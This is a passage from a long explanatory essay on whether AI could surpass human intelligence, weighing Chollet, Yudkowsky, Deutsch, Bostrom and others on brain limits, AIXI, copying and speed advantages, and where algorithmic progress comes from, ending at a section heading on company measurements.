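François Chollet also began with the no-free-lunch theorem in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), and concluded from it that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He was arguing against the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people could design a smarter one, which would design one smarter still, so that AI would soon be far more intelligent than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded passage by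 passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Yudkowsky explains how one method can be more general than another with the example of a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the flips. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

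$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. Within a couple of hundred flips, it does about as well as the specialist on the 73% coin, and it can learn any other bias too. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule only settles on a probability of about one third for heads, whereas a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is more general still. All of these predictors are useless in a world without patterns, but a superintelligence would only have to outperform people in this universe, as a participant observes in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay.

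Chollet next argued that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. He asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus, and doubted that it would survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky grants that the part of the brain that controls movement may be adapted to a human body, but points out that people have learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, though evolution prepared them for neither. He concludes that a mind may need some experience of a new situation without needing a lot.

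Most of Chollet's essay is about culture. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire normal language, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and little mathematics to learn. Much of what people call human intelligence is therefore in books, tools and institutions, and a better brain would improve only one part of that system. Chollet thought that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, which they don't.

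Yudkowsky answers that human brains differ very little from one another. A complex mental ability would need many genes to work together. If it needed ten and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so such an ability could hardly evolve until most people carried the genes. The gap between an average person and John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, is therefore weak evidence of what a different design could do. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and he asks why the same reasoning wouldn't then show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees.

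His best example is AlphaGo Zero. Human skill at Go is cultural in Chollet's sense, because players learn from teachers and records of old games, and no one could rediscover it all alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play millions of perfectly realistic practice games, and no comparable simulator exists for biology or politics. The example therefore disproves the general rule that a machine needs human culture, but Chollet's claim could still hold in fields where experience is slow to collect.

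Chollet's last argument was that no human brain has ever designed a mind better than itself. Civilisation may do so after thousands of years, but he thought the resulting AI would be as unable as a person to design a mind better than its own. Yudkowsky replies that a single system can outdo what a civilisation has achieved, as Deep Blue did at chess. Chollet could answer that a large team built Deep Blue, which played chess well but built nothing itself. Still, the failure of individual people to design a better mind is weak evidence about a machine that could hold a whole research field in memory.

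The two also disagreed about bottlenecks. Chollet said that when one part of a system improves, other parts start to hold it back, and that this is why science advances at a steady pace even though the number of scientists has soared. Yudkowsky largely accepted that recent science has advanced steadily, but blamed human bureaucracy. He guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster would make their work go perhaps 50 times faster, because experiments would still take computing time. That is a large concession to Chollet, but a 50-fold speedup would still be enormous.

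Superintelligence could still exist even if Chollet was right about all of this. He wrote that "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI, but denied that one machine could do it alone and fast.

### How Chollet's view has changed

Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) no longer wrote as if general intelligence didn't exist. He wanted a definition of intelligence that would allow comparisons between two systems and between a system and a human. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into new skills, and designed the first ARC puzzles for this purpose. In an interview clip from AI Podcast, *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but repeats that it typically runs into bottlenecks.

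Chollet has since founded Ndea with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The company combines deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. Kowatek's *Forget Nvidia* says that Ndea wants AI that keeps improving on its own with "no bottlenecks in sight", which is nearly the opposite of what the 2017 essay predicted. This is a start-up's sales pitch rather than a considered theory, but Chollet evidently thinks self-improving AI is worth trying to build.

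In 2024 François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026. The remark concerns the choice of language models as a route to AGI and has no bearing on how far machines could eventually go.

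His post from around spring 2026 is the best guide to his recent view of the limit on intelligence. In it he called intelligence a conversion ratio and compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because polishing a ball that is already nearly round achieves little. He thought people could get most of the benefits of a machine's speed and memory from external tools. In 2017 he had argued that intelligence depended too much on its surroundings for a better brain to matter much, but by 2026 he was arguing that the human brain is already close to the best possible learner.

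Towell accepts that people are very good at learning from few examples but denies that tools make up for a small working memory. A person can hold roughly seven items in mind at once. Someone who writes 500 variables in a notebook can look up any of them, but can still only think about how a few of them relate at a time. There are about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ groups of seven among 500 variables. Checking them all at one a second would take about 47 million years, and a pattern that involves all 500 might not show up in any of the groups. Towell's example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from how hundreds or thousands of its parts affect one another.

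He overstates this a little. You can't tell from any seven of the digits whether a list of 500 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, yet a child can find out by going down the list and keeping a tally. So tools and patience can take people past the limits of working memory if they know what to look for. But a mind that could take in the whole problem at once would be much better at noticing what to look for, which would make it more intelligent in most ordinary senses of the word.

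Nobody can calculate how close human intelligence is to the limit Chollet proposes, just as nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score. Part of the evidence for Chollet's claim was that people did much better than AI on his puzzles, but that lead has mostly gone. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up.

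### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that human-level AI is possible, but that nothing could have a higher kind of intelligence than humans. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood.

His argument depends on what he calls the jump to universality. A writing system with one symbol per word needs a new symbol for every new word, but an alphabet can spell all words, including new ones. No later alphabet can improve on that. Computers made a similar jump when they became able to run any program, and a newer model can't run anything that an older one couldn't run with enough time and memory. Deutsch believes that human ancestors made the same kind of jump when they became able to create explanations. People now understand what happens inside stars, for example, although this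 knowledge was no use to their ancestors on the savannah. An AI could make the jump too, but it would then be a universal explainer, as people are. Deutsch argues that claiming an AI could understand things people never could amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch's argument needs the further claim that human understanding is universal, because universal computation isn't enough. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Nearly everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand the conversation, though the conclusion Searle wanted to draw, that computers don't understand anything, is much more controversial. In the same way, a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program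 without following its thoughts. The many things people have explained are only limited evidence that human understanding is universal, because anything people could never understand wouldn't be among them.

Even if he is right, two universal explainers can differ enormously in speed, memory and error rate. A mind that worked a million times as fast as a person's would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. With enough added storage, a home computer from 1982 could run a modern chess program, but too slowly for a person to play a full game against it.

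Memory matters because some reasoning is very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a question about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. A person reading it nonstop at normal speed would need about 250,000 years. Deutsch could fairly say that mathematicians understand the result, since they know what it states and why the program's method is sound. But they can't go through the steps themselves.

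The effects of small differences in accuracy also grow over a long chain of reasoning. Someone who makes a mistake in 1% of steps gets through 100 steps without one about 37% of the time, but gets through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Someone who makes a mistake in 0.01% of steps gets through 1,000 about 90% of the time. The less accurate reasoner may eventually reach the right answer by checking everything repeatedly, but this takes more time.

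Deutsch accepts that minds can differ in speed and memory, but argues that people can use technology to gain more of both. This may be true, but it is odd to credit a person with a machine's ability when the machine does nearly all the steps. Kelly makes a similar objection to arguments from universal computation. He writes that all thinking is equivalent "if you ignore time", but that two very different computers won't be equivalent in practice. He uses this to argue that silicon will never think quite like a person, but the same point also undermines the idea that humans and machines must be equals because both are universal.

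### Which arguments would exclude superintelligence

The arguments against superintelligence rule out things that a superintelligence doesn't need. Kelly's observation that everything physical is finite rules out only unlimited intelligence. Yudkowsky points out in MIRI's reply that a supernova's heat is also finite, yet nobody could survive it in a fireproof suit. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a mind that does better than chance on average over all conceivable problems. Deutsch's universality would rule out a mind with ideas that people could never understand, however much time and help they had, and Chollet's bottlenecks would rule out a sudden explosion in intelligence.

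Hoel's looser principle would rule out superintelligence if humans were already so close to the limit of what is possible that a machine could far surpass them at some tasks only by doing worse than them at many others. Chollet's 2026 argument would rule it out if humans were near-perfect learners and if speed, memory and accuracy added little to what such learners can do. These conditions concern how close humans happen to be to the limits of what is possible, and neither Hoel nor Chollet has derived them from the nature of intelligence.

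## The case that the human level is no natural stopping point

The human brain evolved under strict limits on energy, speed and size, most of which do not apply to computers. This is the main reason to doubt that the brain is close to the best possible mind, a claim that Hoel's and Chollet's arguments depend on.

### The limits on a brain

The brain uses 20 watts, about a fifth of the body's energy, and has no effective energy reserve, according to *Making BREAD* (2018). An ancestor with a bigger brain needed more food every day, including in bad years, so extra intelligence could spread only if it led to more surviving children despite the need for extra food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

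The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, and light in an optical cable is more than a million times as fast. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) puts computers' advantage in processing speed at a factor of up to a hundred million. The brain makes up for much of this difference by having about 10¹¹ neurons work at once, so a computer's thinking isn't a hundred million times as fast.

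Brain size is limited too, since a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. A computer can fill a building, which may help. Size alone is clearly not enough, since sperm whales have brains more than five times as heavy as ours. A brain also has only one lifetime to learn. Someone who read eight hours a day for seventy years would get through about three billion words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions.

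Brains learn much more from each word than language models do, and they use far less energy. By the figures in *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020), 1,000 kilowatt-hours would run a brain for about six years, but would run the 64 processors that trained BERT, a language model from 2018, for only 80 hours. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) discusses an estimate that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, more than half the power that humanity uses. By that estimate, computers would have to double in efficiency about 40 times to match the brain. But the estimate assumes that a machine needs the brain's raw capacity to match its abilities. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person with far less capacity, and language models already do many kinds of skilled work on a tiny fraction of 10 terawatts.

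Natural selection favoured whatever helped people leave more descendants than their neighbours, which did not require the best possible thinker. It was also limited to small steps that each did more good than harm. Selection does sometimes come close to a physical limit, as in the eye, where a rod cell can respond to a single particle of light. But eyes have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas science is a few centuries old, so selection has had little time to adapt the brain to it.

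In *Science AMA series*, an online question session, Bostrom said humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that we filled this niche because we got there first. Once brains were good enough for farming and writing, culture changed much faster than genes could. Only about 400 generations separate the first farmers from the first computers, too few for evolution to redesign the brain for mathematics. This explains why humans would probably be well below the optimum at abstract work, but not how far below.

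### Whether the human range is narrow

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also claim that the whole range of human ability covers only a small part of a wider scale of intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. He argues, as in his reply to Chollet, that human brains hardly differ from one another, while a chimpanzee's differs from all of them by much more. He thinks multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration because evolution fitted people to hunt deer and argue over the meat. When Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

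This dispute is hard to settle because nobody has defined the units of the intelligence scale. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, points out that similar designs can perform very differently. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest cover a mile about four times as quickly as mediocre ones. AI has also often taken a long time to cross the human range. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. Later AI Impacts studies found that StarCraft programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level, while image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

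Chess shows how much depends on the units. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the usual chess rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player twice as strong has 2-to-1 odds of winning. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. If a strong program has a rating of 3600, the two scales look like this:

| Player | Elo rating | Strength (beginner = 1) |
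| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 800 | 1 |
| World champion | 2800 | 100,000 |
| Strong program | 3600 | 10,000,000 |

The human range covers about 70% of the distance from beginner to program when measured in Elo points, but only 1% when measured in strength. Both figures describe the same games, so whether the human range is narrow depends on the scale. For intelligence in general, people don't even agree on what to measure.

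The anatomical point survives this objection, because small differences between brains do go with large differences in achievement. But it is weaker evidence than it seems about how easily the best brains could be improved. AI Impacts observes that breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, which doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. The same applies to differences between people if many of them come from harmful mutations. AI Impacts takes no view on how far possible minds extend above humans, and a wide human range would be compatible with a lot of room above it.

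### What a digital mind can do

A firmer argument starts from abilities that computers have and brains lack. Genewein and colleagues say computers have them because an AI is a program whose complete code and memory can be read, stored and copied.

Speed is the simplest advantage machines can have over people. A language model can read several books in seconds, and more computing power can make it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. Bostrom calls a mind that does what a person does, only much faster, a speed superintelligence. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes a passage from his book in which a simulated brain running 10,000 times as fast as a real one reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Memory is another advantage. Today's models have memorised large parts of the internet, and a computer's working memory can grow far beyond the roughly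 seven items a person can keep in mind.

Copying may matter more than either. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next one takes just as long. A developer who has trained one capable system can duplicate it, with everything it has learned, in about the time it takes to copy a large file. The developer can also pause the copies and restart them when there is work.

Copies can also share experience. If they have the same design, they can average the changes that each one's experience would make to the network's adjustable numbers, so all of them learn from what any of them did. People have to put their experience into words, which loses most of it. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's actions isn't always enough to learn how to act, because it may leave out what that person knew at the time. Finally, an AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer,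 or spread itself over several, while a person keeps the same brain for life.

These advantages grow as computers improve, but they may have a drawback. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people have to build compact models of the world and of each other because they can take in and pass on so little information compared with what their brains can process. A machine without this bottleneck might never need deep abstractions, and so might not learn them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models at least some human abstractions, but they leave open whether this is enough.

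### A thousand copies for a year

If a laboratory ran a thousand copies of an AI system exactly as able as one skilled researcher, without a break for a year, and each copy thought ten times as fast as a person, together they would do 10,000 years of thinking. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so this equals nearly 44,000 working years, or more than a thousand forty-year careers. These figures assume, for now, that the copies never duplicate each other's work or wait for anything in the outside world.

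Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If this continued, and if running a copy ten times faster cost ten times as much, the budget that runs one copy at human speed today would run a thousand copies at ten times human speed within seven years.

But the copies can't share out every kind of work. Suppose a project contains some steps that must follow one another and others that can go on side by side. The time it takes is

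$$T = \frac{1}{s}\left(q + \frac{w}{N}\right)$$

- $q$ is the number of years one person would need for the steps that must follow one another.
- $w$ is the number of years one person would need for the steps that can go on side by side.
- $N$ is the number of copies.
- $s$ is how many times as fast as a person each copy thinks.

If a project would take one person 100 years, including five years of steps that must be done in order, a thousand AI copies that each work ten times as fast as the person could finish it in about six months. That is about 200 times as fast, even though the copies together have 10,000 times the person's thinking capacity. Adding another thousand copies would save less than two days, while doubling the speed of each copy would save about three months. If the project includes a two-year medical trial, it will take at least two years regardless of the number of copies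 or their speed.

### AIXI and the theoretical upper end

These copies are still only as clever as a good researcher. For the most intelligent agent that mathematics allows, the best available theory is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the agent with the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the same as before, and $\arg\max$ picks the agent $\pi$ that makes the sum largest. Before each action, AIXI assigns weights to the computable environments that fit what it has seen so far, as Solomonoff's predictor does. It then finds the plan with the highest expected reward across all of them, takes the first step, observes the result, adjusts the weights and starts again.

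Suppose only two environments still fit AIXI's observations, one with a description of 10 bits and the other with one of 12. The simpler one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. In both, a left-hand lever always gives 1 point. A right-hand lever gives nothing in the simpler environment and 2 points a turn in the other. With one turn left, AIXI pulls the left lever, because the right one gives only 0.4 points on average. With ten turns left, it tries the right lever first. It has a 20% chance of getting 20 points and an 80% chance of getting nothing on the first turn and 9 points from the left lever after that. The average is 11.2 points, compared with 10 for pulling the left lever every time. Trying the right lever is worthwhile whenever more than four turns remain. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for curiosity, because it explores whenever doing so raises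 its expected score.

A specialist can beat AIXI in a particular environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average score across all environments. People do badly in many of them, so AIXI is above us on this scale, which therefore extends beyond the human level.

That shows there is room above humans, but not that any machine could reach it. No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's predictor, but some programs approximate AIXI. Joel Veness and colleagues built one that learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. In theory such programs keep getting better with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say that the simplest kind needs very rapidly growing amounts of it to make steady gains. Some of AIXI's lead over people comes from feats like predicting the output of a good cipher, which no physical machine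 is likely to manage. The theory is consistent with the best mind anyone could build being vastly above us or only a little above.

Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building engines. But engineers can calculate the maximum efficiency of a heat engine and measure how close a real one comes. Nobody can calculate how well AIXI would perform or measure how close a human comes to it. Another weakness is that AIXI is not a program, so it can't be part of any environment it considers or reason about itself as an object in the world. A recent extension of the theory allows for agents that can.

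### Where AI could level off

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, lists several different ceilings that a rapidly improving AI could hit:

- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to gain knowledge. It could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** Even with ideal algorithms and hardware, our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to others would be slow.
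- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may fall far short of what the same computing power could achieve with another method.
- **Training data.** There is little information to learn from in many fields, especially where knowledge depends on context or is hard to put into words.
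- **Earlier limits.** Progress could stall before any of these points because of some weakness in the AI that began the process.

Only the first two ceilings would apply to every possible machine, so only they bear on the ceiling question in its strict sense. The others are limits of particular technologies, which better ones could lift, though possibly after a plateau of many years. Ord warns that writers on self-improving AI sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat it as perfectly rational. Self-improvement might stop much lower, and two self-improving systems might stop at different levels.

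The brain does not appear to be near the physical limit on how much computing a given amount of energy allows. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* puts the number of synapses in the brain at 10¹⁵. If each passes on about one signal a second, the brain's 20 watts comes to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal, nearly seven million times Landauer's minimum. The usable room for improvement is smaller, because a synapse does more than erase a bit and nobody knows how to build a practical computer that runs close to the minimum. Even so, energy alone seems unlikely to cap intelligence at the human level.

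### Whether more copies and more speed amount to more intelligence

Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, "at least" if one counts collectives of AI systems. That qualification makes their conclusion much easier to defend. Their bar for superintelligence is tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. Twenty thousand experts would do 200,000 working years of labour in that time. Each copy in the example, running at ten times human speed, does about 44 working years in a year, so some 4,600 copies of an expert could do the same amount of work in one year. If they worked together as well as the experts would, they would roughly meet that bar, and a larger group could pass it without any member being smarter than a human expert.

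Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, and it needn't be faster than they are, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*. Collectives do best on problems that divide into parts which members can solve separately and check. Some very hard problems seem to divide well enough. About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026). A corporation can design an airliner that none of its employees could design alone, although AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense.

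Other problems depend on the quality of a single judgement. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with the help of expert advisers.

Another weakness of copies of one system is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With 101 identical copies that all make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than one copy. Genewein and colleagues say that today's AI groups often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising, and that how much intelligence a group of similar models can gain is an open question.

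Extra speed also helps less when the number of possibilities multiplies at each step. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so checking every line one turn deeper takes 35 times as much calculation. A computer 10,000 times as fast would see only two or three turns further ahead. Good chess programs do much better because they have learned which moves to ignore. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues report that giving today's language models more time to think helps, but the gains level off fairly quickly.

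The best evidence on the other side is human history. People went from stone tools to spaceflight with much the same brains, through larger numbers, more time and better ways of passing on what they had learned. A thousand chimpanzees thinking ten times as fast would presumably never have done this, because chimpanzees build very little on each other's discoveries. Number and speed can therefore produce abilities that no individual has, provided individuals can keep and add to what others discover. An AI system whose copies could do this as well as people would have a realistic route past the human level, even if no single copy became much cleverer than a person. If each copy lost everything between sessions and had no good way to store its discoveries for other copies, the system would mostly produce more of the same work.

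## Where AI advances come from, and how fast automated research could supply them

If copies of an AI system can build on each other's discoveries, they could do AI research and look for whatever AI still needs to reach human level. How long that would take depends on where AI advances come from. Hassabis's estimate of "one or two more big breakthroughs" assumes that progress comes mainly from a few large ideas. If it comes from thousands of small improvements, better data, or more computing power, we can't learn much about how far away human-level AI is by counting the missing breakthroughs.

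### Computing power, algorithms and data

Genewein and colleagues get their estimate of effective compute growth by multiplying three trends. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and spending on hardware about 2.5 times a year over the last one. Algorithms have also improved, so that reaching a given performance takes about a third as much calculation each year as the year before. Together these give

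$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25,$$

which they round down to tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute 45% of this growth, spending 38% and better hardware 17%. Each factor is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold a year for algorithms, which would double the total.

They attribute the gains from algorithms mostly to many small changes that add up. Experiments at MIT are evidence against this. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, varied one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version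 needed to reach a fixed score at predicting unseen text. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, improved it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Allowing for better data and other things they didn't test brings the total to about 76-fold, far below the estimated 22,000.

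Most of the difference seems to come from scale. The efficiency gain from a new method is

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'}$$

- $C$ is the computing power that the old method uses.
- $C'$ is the computing power that the new method needs to reach the same performance.
- $f(C)$ is the gain. If it is 3, the new method needs a third as much.

Researchers had usually treated this gain as a fixed number. Gundlach and colleagues found that it is roughly fixed for most changes, but that the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grows with computing power, $C$. For example, if a gain grew with the fourth root of $C$, every 10,000-fold increase in computing power would multiply it by ten. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolated to the largest computing budgets, the gain is about 77-fold for 2017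 and 352-fold for 2023.

Their total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of it. Most of the rest comes from Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text.

These results also make the yearly factor of three harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers. Some of what looks like a steady flow of new algorithms may therefore be a few old ideas that produce larger gains as budgets rise.

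The largest network in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, so the figures for 2023 are very long extrapolations. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't experiment with data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, chose a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains also overlap. Together, the newest design and newest data made training about 15 times as efficient, less than the 44 times you would get by multiplying the separate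 gains.

The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger part of the web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the pages that help a model most. Patel and Han warn that such filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure for much of the work on model design, because its main benefit was to stop very large training runs from breaking down.

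The two studies are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their study leaves out the largest invention in the MIT study. Both studies found that later design changes brought less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that most software progress may come from better data and a few changes that matter more at larger scale.

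Neither study covers the kind of reinforcement learning that produced *DeepSeek-R1*, although Patel and Han credit reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the past two years. The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* calls the switch to this method the main algorithmic improvement of recent years, but one that depends heavily on the right data.

So there is some support for the idea that a few large advances matter most. But a list of missing breakthroughs leaves out growth in computing power and work on data. The transformer was as useful as it was because the computing power in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, and much of the remaining progress came from laborious work on data.

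### The making of the transformer

Even the transformer may not be a single idea. Before 2017, most of the best translation programs used the LSTM, a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, which loses details. Each step has to wait for the one before, so extra processors do little to speed up reading a long text.

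In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio reduced the loss of detail by adding attention. Their network could use every word of the original sentence, weighting each by its relevance to the next word of the translation. Other parts soon followed. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues trained networks more than a hundred layers deep by adding shortcuts between layers. In 2016 Jimmy Ba and colleagues found a way to keep the signals in each layer within a stable range, and Ankur Parikh and colleagues built a network that compared pairs of sentences using attention, without processing them word by word.

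*Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, put these parts together in 2017. It dropped the running summary and let every word draw information directly from the others:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

- $q_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the network calculates for word $i$. Roughly, it represents what that word is looking for.
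- $k_j$ is a similar list for word $j$, which represents what that word has to offer.
- $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a single number that is large when the two lists match.
- $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that word $i$ gives to word $j$. The shares add up to 1.
- $v_j$ is the information that word $j$ passes on.
- $y_i$ is the new description of word $i$.

Suppose that in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" has a match of 2 with "trophy" and 1 with "suitcase", after division by $\sqrt{d}$, and that every other word has a much lower match. "Trophy" then gets 73% of the attention and "suitcase" 27%, so the new description of "it" is mostly about the trophy.

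The new components were modest. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep the numbers manageable, ran several such comparisons side by side in each layer, and added a signal for each word's position. Their larger change was dropping word-by-word reading, which let a computer process all the words of a training text at once. After three and a half days of training on eight processors, their system translated English into German better than every earlier system.

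The transformer is one advance if we count designs and perhaps half a dozen if we count parts, most of which other researchers had already invented. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel thinks current AI is very good at this kind of work, which takes persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

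The parts that belonged together are easier to identify in hindsight. A program that tried thousands of combinations in 2015 would also have had to recognise the right one from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea that helps at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, or could even make results worse. An almost eightfold gain would have been easy to notice, but the next idea of this kind might show no early advantage.

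### Whether AI can check its own research

Patel's main argument is that AI research is largely a verifiable task, like the parts of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest. He accepts that AI has done better at proofs and counterexamples than at inventing new fields of mathematics. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians value a result mostly for the understanding it brings. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method improves a model, which they can find out by training one, and they have needed little new theory. So trying huge numbers of well-defined ideas would be far more useful to them than to mathematicians.

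Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody has to define a measure of progress before a machine can improve on it. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague concepts into targets that a model can't reach by cheating, and that this takes data and practice environments that Patel simply assumes AI will produce.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist. They include how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that good learning methods tend to be general. For example, Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at producing text and images. As for data, most of the improvement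 that he and Han measured came from better filtering, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in the text's subject.

The record of these measures partly supports Wu. Astra has already mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but even the test's makers weren't persuaded that it was AGI. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. The general relativity test would be harder to pass with a narrow skill, but each attempt requires training a new model on old texts, so feedback is slow and expensive. Patel's argument works best for making training more efficient and is weaker for abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure, which may include some of the missing advances.

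Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the related worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow self-improving AI but probably not stop it from accelerating.

### What the companies have measured

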